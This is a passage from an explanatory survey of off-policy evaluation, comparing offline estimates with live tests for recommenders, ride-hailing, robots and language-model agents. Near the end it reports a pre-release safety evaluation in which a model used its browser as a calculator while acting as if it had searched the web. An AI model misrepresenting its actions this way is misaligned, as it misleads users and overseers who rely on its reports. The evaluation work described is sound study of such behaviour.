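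In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the set of videos the old system favoured. Viewing time did not change significantly, but users watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, for showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%. Large weights were harmful even without the state ratio. Raising the cap on them from about 20 to 148 lowered viewing time by 0.52%. These results show that the simplified weights were useful for training, but not how much the state ratio would have mattered. Tests lasting a few days would also miss slow changes in users.

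Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that the difference in state visits "cannot be computed in practice". Their music recommender, developed at the Russian company VK, learns from whole listening sessions and uses up to ten action ratios, starting at the current step. It drops the ratios for earlier steps. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved that the average product of those ratios is the state ratio, so the method leaves out the same correction as YouTube's, although Matveev and colleagues argue that it avoids the bias from ignoring state visits.

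The difficulty is real, though, because the state here is a user's whole history, which no two users share. An auditor could estimate a state ratio only after compressing the history into a shorter summary, which carries the same risks as grouping states.

### Large catalogues and fixed rankings

When a platform has millions of items, most have few or no records in any given user state. Showing several items at once makes the records much sparser. *RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset from the shop in a NetEase game. The shop has only 283 items, but there are about 6 × 10^17 valid ways to fill a page of nine.

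Chen and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that a user interacts with at most one item on a page, and that the reward from that item does not depend on the others shown. The second assumption can be wrong in a shop, where Wang and colleagues note that people are more likely to buy an item when similar but more expensive ones surround it.

Many rankers always show the items with the highest scores, so their logs contain no alternatives. To handle this, Chen and colleagues train a network to predict the choices of all the old recommenders together. If one recommender always picks video A for a certain kind of user and another always picks B, the combined log looks like a random choice between them. The network estimates the missing probabilities, but the log still has no records of videos that none of the recommenders showed. The estimates can also be misleading if the recommenders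 served different users in ways the state does not record.

Deliberately randomizing some recommendations is a better remedy, and it need not reduce viewing time. When YouTube sampled some recommendations instead of always showing the top ones, viewing time did not change significantly. Giving 5% of users sampled recommendations and training on the resulting data raised viewing time by 0.07%.

### Offline predictions and live results

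Wang and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between offline estimates and a live test. They trained recommenders with three standard algorithms, A2C, DQN and PPO, and compared them with the shop's existing recommender for a month. In the table, the doubly robust and live figures are relative to the old policy, which scores 1.

| Algorithm | Doubly robust estimates (two versions) | Reward in a learned simulator | Live sales |
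|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.77 and 0.93 | 282 | 1.19 |
| DQN | 1.43 and 1.66 | 226 | 1.14 |
| PPO | 1.24 and 1.45 | 320 | 1.24 |

The doubly robust estimates predicted that A2C would do 7% to 23% worse than the old policy, but it sold 19% more in the live test. They also ranked DQN first, but it came last of the three algorithms tested live. Plain trajectory weights gave scores of about 9 for all three and 131 for a fourth. The comparison is imperfect because the doubly robust estimates treat each page separately, while the live test covered visits of several pages.

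The simulator covered several pages and ranked the three algorithms correctly, but it exaggerated the differences between them. PPO earned 41% more than DQN in the simulator but sold only 8% more in the live test.

The VK study has no live test, and its estimates disagree. The average logged reward per session was 0.59. For three new recommenders, trajectory weighting gave estimates of 1.31 to 1.47, a model of user feedback gave about 0.53 to 0.54, and a doubly robust estimator gave 0.60 to 0.63. The recommender with the estimate of 1.31 was just trained to predict the next item in the logs, so it seems unlikely to more than double the reward. Matveev and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to clipped weights and errors in the estimated behaviour policy.

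*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on a narrower question: how much engagement Netflix would lose by removing a row of titles from its home page. Netflix adds some randomness to its choices and logs the probabilities, so the weights are known. Across 11 live tests that removed rows, the estimates had an R² of 0.82 with the measured losses. This R² describes how well the estimates track differences between tests, not the typical size of their errors. The method also corrects only for what the page shows, and removing one row probably changes users' later states much less than replacing the whole recommender would.

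None of these studies compares a fitted occupancy ratio with a live test, so they provide little evidence about how accurately an auditor could predict the time users would spend in each state.

### Following platforms over time

In ride-hailing, the relevant state is that of the whole city, because each dispatch decision affects where drivers will be later. In *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020) analysed a company's two-week test of a rule that assigns orders to nearby drivers who have almost finished a trip. The company alternated between the old and new rules every half hour. The paper modelled the city's state using the number of requests, the drivers' time online and a measure of how well supply met demand.

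Shi and colleagues fitted a Q-function for each rule and tested the difference. By the end of day 12, they had found a significant increase of almost 2% in drivers' income. An ordinary t-test, which ignores effects on later half-hours, gave a p-value of 0.18. When the company compared the old rule with itself, the Q-function method correctly found no significant difference. The new rule's true effect is unknown, though, and the method's discount factor of 0.6 gives an effective horizon of only 75 minutes.

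They rejected methods based on action ratios because the schedule fixed the rule in every half hour, so each rule's probability was either 0 or 1. This rules out trajectory weights. A method that learns the state-action ratio directly could still work if the state does not include the time slot, because the log would then contain both rules in similar states. Ordinary logs would be less suitable than the experiment because staff intervene during severe weather and large events that the logs do not record.

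Uber faces the further problem that it cannot observe what its customers think of the service. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) describe its approach in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* Without the full state, general off-policy methods usually have a variance that grows exponentially with the horizon. Uber's system, Chronos, therefore asks only what would happen if food deliveries were delayed slightly more or less often. Its estimate is the average, over all customers and days, of

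[D/p(x) − (1−D)/(1−p(x))] × (the customer's value from that day through the next K days).

Here D is 1 for a delayed order and 0 for one that arrived on time, x describes the order, and p(x) is the estimated probability of a delay. Days without an order count as zero. The formula uses only one probability weight per order, however long the horizon. It requires delays to be effectively random among orders with the same recorded characteristics.

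Uber's results are confidential, so Qiu and colleagues tested Chronos in a simulated market with 100,000 customers, where this condition holds by design. A faster dispatch rule reduced the delay rate by about 4 percentage points. In a long simulated experiment, the rule raised customer value by 0.9% in the first week, about 4% by the fourth, and 5.8% in weeks 14 to 17. Chronos used earlier records and the reduction in delays to predict a gain of 5.3% to 5.6%. A plain comparison of delayed and punctual orders predicted a gain of more than 60%. Chronos suits small changes to an existing service, and these results do not show that it could predict the effects of a very different policy.

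In *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) used early reactions to predict later ones. The usual method assumes that early signals such as clicks and likes capture the whole effect of a recommendation. They instead weight each record by how much more likely its early signals are under the new policy than under the old one, and use a fitted model for effects that these signals miss. The weights vary less than ratios of action probabilities because many different items lead to the same reactions.

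The method was tested on three recommenders at a music streaming service, with about four million users. It used first-week signals to predict streams in the third week, and its mean squared errors were 8% to 13% lower than those of a doubly robust estimate, a modest gain over a short period. The method reweights reactions to a recommendation, so it does not predict how much time users would spend in each state.

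### When users affect one another

Most of these methods treat each user as a separate process, but users of a platform share drivers, sellers and popular content. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (2025) points out that one rider's booking changes which drivers are available to the next rider. As a result, the bias in a simple A/B comparison can be as large as the treatment effect.

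Content platforms have a similar problem when they test a new recommender on a small share of users. The new recommender cannot make niche content popular, and creators have little reason to adapt to it, so it is tested on a platform that the old recommender shaped. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe this problem in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. They report that a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive one afterwards, and that some ranking changes also had larger benefits after launch. They give no figures, and other changes on the platform could have contributed.

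An offline audit has the same weakness, since the logs are made before the new policy has served anyone. Reweighting can change the mix of logged users, but it cannot show how creators would respond to the new policy. A policy can also change the data the recommender later trains on. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models how temporarily promoting one kind of content generates feedback that changes recommendations after the promotion ends.

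An auditor can include these effects by treating the whole platform as one system, as Shi and colleagues did with a city. But this leaves very little data. Their two-week experiment had only 672 half-hour records, and a state that included every creator's behaviour would never repeat. The auditor can instead simulate the participants' responses. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) does this for a short-term job platform, and compares recommenders only after workers' lists of favourite employers have stopped growing. The answer depends on how well the simulation represents people's behaviour.

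### When a live test is better

A recommender platform can often run a small live test easily, by trying the new policy on a few users and withdrawing it if it goes wrong. The test records real reactions to the new policy, so the platform doesn't need an occupancy ratio. Companies with good simulators still rely on live tests. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, trains its matching policies in a simulator, but *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) reports a 28-day live comparison in five Brazilian cities, with about 100,000 ride requests a day.

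A live test's main weakness is that it may end before users have changed. In the video example, the new policy's click rate would average 38.7% over each user's first ten recommendations and 30.1% over the first hundred, compared with 27.9% in the long run. A test can also underestimate the long-run effect, as Qiu and colleagues found when they simulated a 25% increase in couriers. A four-week test that switched the increase on and off every three hours showed a 2.4% gain in customer value, when the true long-run gain was 10.9%. Multiplying the measured fall in delays by Chronos's estimate of the long-term effect of delays gave 10.7%.

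An offline audit is most useful before a live test that could seriously harm users, when there are too many candidates to test live, or when the important effects take months to appear. In the last case, the best data may come from a short live test. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Estimating Long-term Treatment Effects* (2022) predicts long-term rewards from transitions in a short experiment, drawing on the work of Liu and colleagues and on DualDICE.

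The short experiment records the new policy's actions, but it may miss states that users reach later, as *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (2025) warns. In the video example, 44% of users would be bored after ten recommendations, so even a short test would show how bored users behave. But if users cancelled their subscriptions only after six months of boredom, the test would record none of those cancellations.

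## Robots, vehicles and software agents

The owner of a robot or vehicle can often give a new policy a few supervised runs before deploying it. These runs are expensive, so the auditor has to decide how to use them. If the auditor simply runs the new policy, it may spend much of its time in states that the logs already cover well.

Li and colleagues keep the existing logs fixed and add a small number of trials under a separate trial policy. They design this policy to reach state-action pairs that the target policy would visit often but that are rare in the logs.

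### Designing the trials

Suppose there are n logged runs and B trials, so that trials make up a share α = B/(n+B) of the combined data. The combined data then have the occupancy

q = (1−α)b + αx,

where b is the occupancy of the logs and x is that of the trial policy. The auditor chooses x to minimise the chi-squared mismatch Σ d²/q, where d is the target policy's occupancy.

The auditor can't choose x freely, because a trial has to reach each state through the states that lead to it. In the three-state machine, for example, no trial can visit hazard without first passing through degraded. So x must satisfy the balance equation in every state, and Li and colleagues call these conditions flow constraints. Any non-negative x that satisfies them is the occupancy of some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. The mismatch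 is convex in x and the constraints are linear, so standard software can find the best design.

The best mismatch is never more than 1/α, because using the target policy for the trials keeps it within that limit. It reaches its minimum of 1 only if (1−α)b is no larger than d for every pair, because trials can add visits to rare states but can't remove surplus visits from the logs.

In the three-state machine, the logs alone have a mismatch of 7.3. If a tenth of the runs are trials under the target policy, the mismatch falls to 3.1. The best design runs the machine fast all the time and lowers the mismatch to 2.7. The gain over the target policy is modest here because that policy already runs the machine fast 80% of the time.

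The calculation requires the transition probabilities and the target policy's occupancy, which the auditor doesn't know at the start. Li and colleagues therefore alternate between planning and collecting:

1. Count the transitions in all the data so far, and use them to project the target policy forward and estimate its occupancy.
2. Find the trial occupancy that best complements the data already collected.
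3. Run part of the trial budget under the resulting policy, and add the new runs to the data.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out. Then re-estimate the target policy's occupancy and divide it by the frequencies in the combined data to get the final weights.

They use three rounds. More rounds would give more chances to correct the plan but leave fewer trials in each.

For continuous states, the method groups similar states into cells and estimates the target policy's occupancy by simulating that policy in five learned models. Errors in the grouping or the models can therefore affect both the choice of trials and the final estimate.

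### Three tests of targeted trials

The first test, Gridworld, is a grid of 15 squares with a wall between the start and the goal. The target policy takes a detour to the goal and earns a total discounted reward of about 3.02 in 20 steps. The behaviour policy moves mostly at random with a drift to the left, so it rarely reaches the squares that matter.

With 100 logged runs, MIS on the logs alone had a mean squared error of 8.8, while always answering zero would give an error of 9.1. Adding five designed trials reduced the error to 0.085, compared with 0.744 for five runs of the target policy and 8.5 for five trials with random actions. The design's advantage shrank as the number of trials grew, and with 50 trials the errors were 0.016 for the design and 0.019 for the target policy.

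The second test, LunarLander, is a simulated landing craft with eight state variables. The behaviour policy is a trained lander. The target policy is the same except that, close to the ground, it fires the left engine 20% of the time, which pushes the craft into low-altitude states that the logs rarely contain. The target policy's true value is about 14. With 1,000 logged landings, the squared error was 121 for the logs alone, 75 after 50 runs of the target policy and 28 after 50 designed trials. Designed trials had the lowest error of the three kinds in all 15 combinations of log size and budget. But their estimate was still rough, since a squared error of 28 is a typical error of about 5 on a value of 14.

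The third test replays recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a driving simulator. The behaviour policy follows the recorded human driver, and the target policy is a driving program trained by reinforcement learning. The reward is a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. The table gives the root-mean-square error over 50 repetitions.

| Logged runs | Trials | Logs only | Random trials | Target-policy trials | Designed trials |
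|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0382 | 0.0357 | 0.0311 | 0.0248 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0382 | 0.0314 | 0.0234 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0383 | 0.0285 | 0.0188 | 0.0143 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.0386 | 0.0251 | 0.0144 | 0.0139 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.0377 | 0.0300 | 0.0207 | 0.0113 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0403 | 0.0288 | 0.0155 | 0.0172 |

With 1,000 logged runs, 50 designed trials reduced the error by 70%. With 500 logged runs and 100 trials, running the target policy did slightly better than the designed trials, though the difference is no larger than the standard error. In the two cases where trials make up a sixth of the data, the two approaches are about equally accurate. Designed trials are therefore most useful when there are few trials compared with logged runs.

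Estimates made from the logs alone have about the same error whatever the size of the log. A likely reason is that human drivers seldom leave the road or hit anything, so the logs contain few penalties to reweight.

The driving test is less demanding than it may appear. Its effective horizon is one second, because each step lasts a tenth of a second and the discount factor is 0.9. Everything after the first three seconds has only 4% of the weight. All the trials took place in the simulator, and the test scored the predicted penalty, not the time spent in dangerous situations. Li and colleagues also did not compare their method with simply running the target policy in the trials and averaging its rewards, without using the logs. This needs no weights or transition model, and it might do well with 100 or 200 trials.

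### Keeping the trials safe

Li and colleagues' design puts no limit on the harm a trial can do. It directs trials to states that are missing from the logs, and they may be missing because the operators had good reason to avoid them. In the three-state machine, the best trial policy would be more dangerous than the target policy, spending 12% of its time in hazard compared with 8.7%.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection to earlier methods that choose a data-collection policy to reduce variance. They instead minimise the variance subject to a safety constraint, and prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased and has lower variance than one obtained by running the target policy. *SaVeR* (2024) requires the expected reward during data collection to stay close to that of a baseline policy.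 This limits the average loss of reward across trials but could still allow an occasional disastrous trial.

An auditor could easily add a safety limit to Li and colleagues' design. The design problem is already written in terms of occupancies, so "at most 2% of trial time in hazard" is one more linear constraint. But the limit would depend on the estimated transition probabilities, which are least reliable in the states the trials are meant to explore. If nobody has run a degraded machine fast, the limit would rest on the algorithm's default guess. The first round should therefore be small and closely supervised.

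### Testing robots in generated video

A robot maker can test a policy without physical danger by running it in a learned simulator. For robots that act on camera images, the simulator is often a video world model, a network that generates the images the robot would see after each action. The policy responds to these images, and a person or another model judges whether it completed the task. Most studies of this approach report success rates rather than where the policy spends its time. Several have checked their predictions on real robots.

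*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, is one of the largest studies in this area. It compared predictions from the Veo video model with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

The team also edited the starting images to add a distracting toy, a new background or an unfamiliar object. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would disrupt the best policy most and distracting toys would disrupt it least. Across these conditions, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86.

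The same editing lets researchers run tests that would be unsafe with real equipment. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both behaviours on the real robot with props. Reweighting old logs could not have revealed either problem if the logs contained no such scenes. But the simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and new objects sometimes appeared when the gripper touched something.

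Other studies report close agreement with real robots. *WorldEval* (2025) found a strong correlation in over 1,000 real trials, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions. But in that study the model received the policy's sequence of actions for each session, so the policy never had to respond to generated images. An auditor would not have those sequences before the policy's first run.

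The results also depend on how the model is trained and how many sampling steps it uses. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the average correlation over four tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.89 when training included supervision on the state as well as the images. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared five world models on three robot policies. With only two sampling steps per prediction, some of the models ranked two of the policies in the wrong order.

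Predictions can have a large error even when they correlate highly with actual results or rank policies correctly. The Veo simulator was too pessimistic, while several other models were too optimistic because they showed robots completing tasks that had failed. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this optimism in a set of earlier models, using a physics simulator as the reference instead of a real robot. By its fitted line, a policy with a true success rate of 10% would get a prediction of 18%, while one with a true rate of 90% would get 91%, so the weakest policies gain the most from the error. DreamTrue's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

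An auditor could use such a simulator to estimate occupancy by measuring the share of generated frames in which the robot is somewhere it should not be. *PlayWorld* comes closest to testing this. It compared how often different kinds of failure occurred in generated and real runs, and found that the frequencies broadly agreed. But if the model tends to turn failures into successes, the estimate will be too low.

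### Language-model agents

In each turn, a language-model agent reads the conversation, writes a reply or calls a tool, and then reads the result. An operator might want to know how often a new agent would end up with access to private files or stuck repeating a failed command. No published study appears to have estimated an occupancy ratio for such an agent. None of the three tests in Li and colleagues' paper involves a language model, although its title mentions AI agents.

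The main obstacle is that the agent's state is the whole conversation, and for a full history the occupancy ratio reduces to the trajectory weight. Chen and colleagues add in their survey that a new agent meets prompts and tool results that never appear in the logs, and that users' intentions are not recorded. They list as an open problem what can be learned from logs about the ratio for a single turn when user behavior is unknown.

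Work on density ratios for agents usually has a different purpose. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies, and puts more weight on turns where the reference model was unsure. It uses these ratios to train an agent and does not estimate which situations the agent would reach.

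In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) evaluate new agents from old logs using a learned simulator. The simulator generates a compressed version of the next observation, the new agent responds, and this repeats until the task ends. They tested it on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, all in text. For some runs, the new agent's probability and the logged agent's differed by a factor of about 10^15, which rules out trajectory weights.

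The simulator's average rank correlation with real performance was 0.82, compared with 0.10 for FQE and −0.61 for trajectory weighting. Normalised trajectory weights reached 0.48, but partly because their estimates were so small that rounding produced ties. The ranking task was fairly easy. In five of the six comparisons, the candidates were one agent and four copies of it that took random actions 25% to 100% of the time. With only five candidates, the correlations are very uncertain, and one 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The simulator predicted total reward, but an auditor could train one like it to predict a hazard marker instead.

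OpenAI has come closer to auditing a real deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the predicted rate. Like the correction used in YouTube's recommender, this method accounts for the new model's actions but not for the states it would reach, because the conversations before each reply still come from the earlier model.

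Williams and colleagues measured how much this omission matters. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and to conversations from its own later deployment. Using the older conversations would, on its own, have put the worst prediction off by a factor of about 2.5. The actual worst error was a factor of 21, mainly because the test setup differed from the live system. It occurred for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

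Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a simple guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model also did well. The simulation was more accurate than this guess for only 11 of the 20 categories, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

These results suggest that the state correction is fairly small for chat when one model replaces a similar one. Users write half of each conversation, and the two models' replies probably lead to similar conversations. The correction could be much larger for agents, whose own actions determine most of what they see next. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each can change files or other systems that later calls depend on.

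Letting an untested agent act on live systems would defeat the purpose of the audit, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool results and read-only network services. A separate model was used to distinguish real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. The test compared continuations of the same logged session, so it does not show that errors would stay small over a long task in which the new agent took a different path from the start.

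Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble, then using weights to correct for the oversampling.

An occupancy audit of an agent would probably need a much coarser description of the state, such as the agent's permissions, the kind of tool it last used and whether that call failed. The auditor could sample the new agent's replies to logged conversations, sort them into a few kinds of action, and count where each kind led in the logs. Projecting these counts forward would give an estimated occupancy. This estimate may be wrong because the agent reacts to the full conversation rather than just the coarse state. Once the agent is writing its own conversations, it may act differently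 in the same coarse state, and the auditor could not detect this from the old logs.
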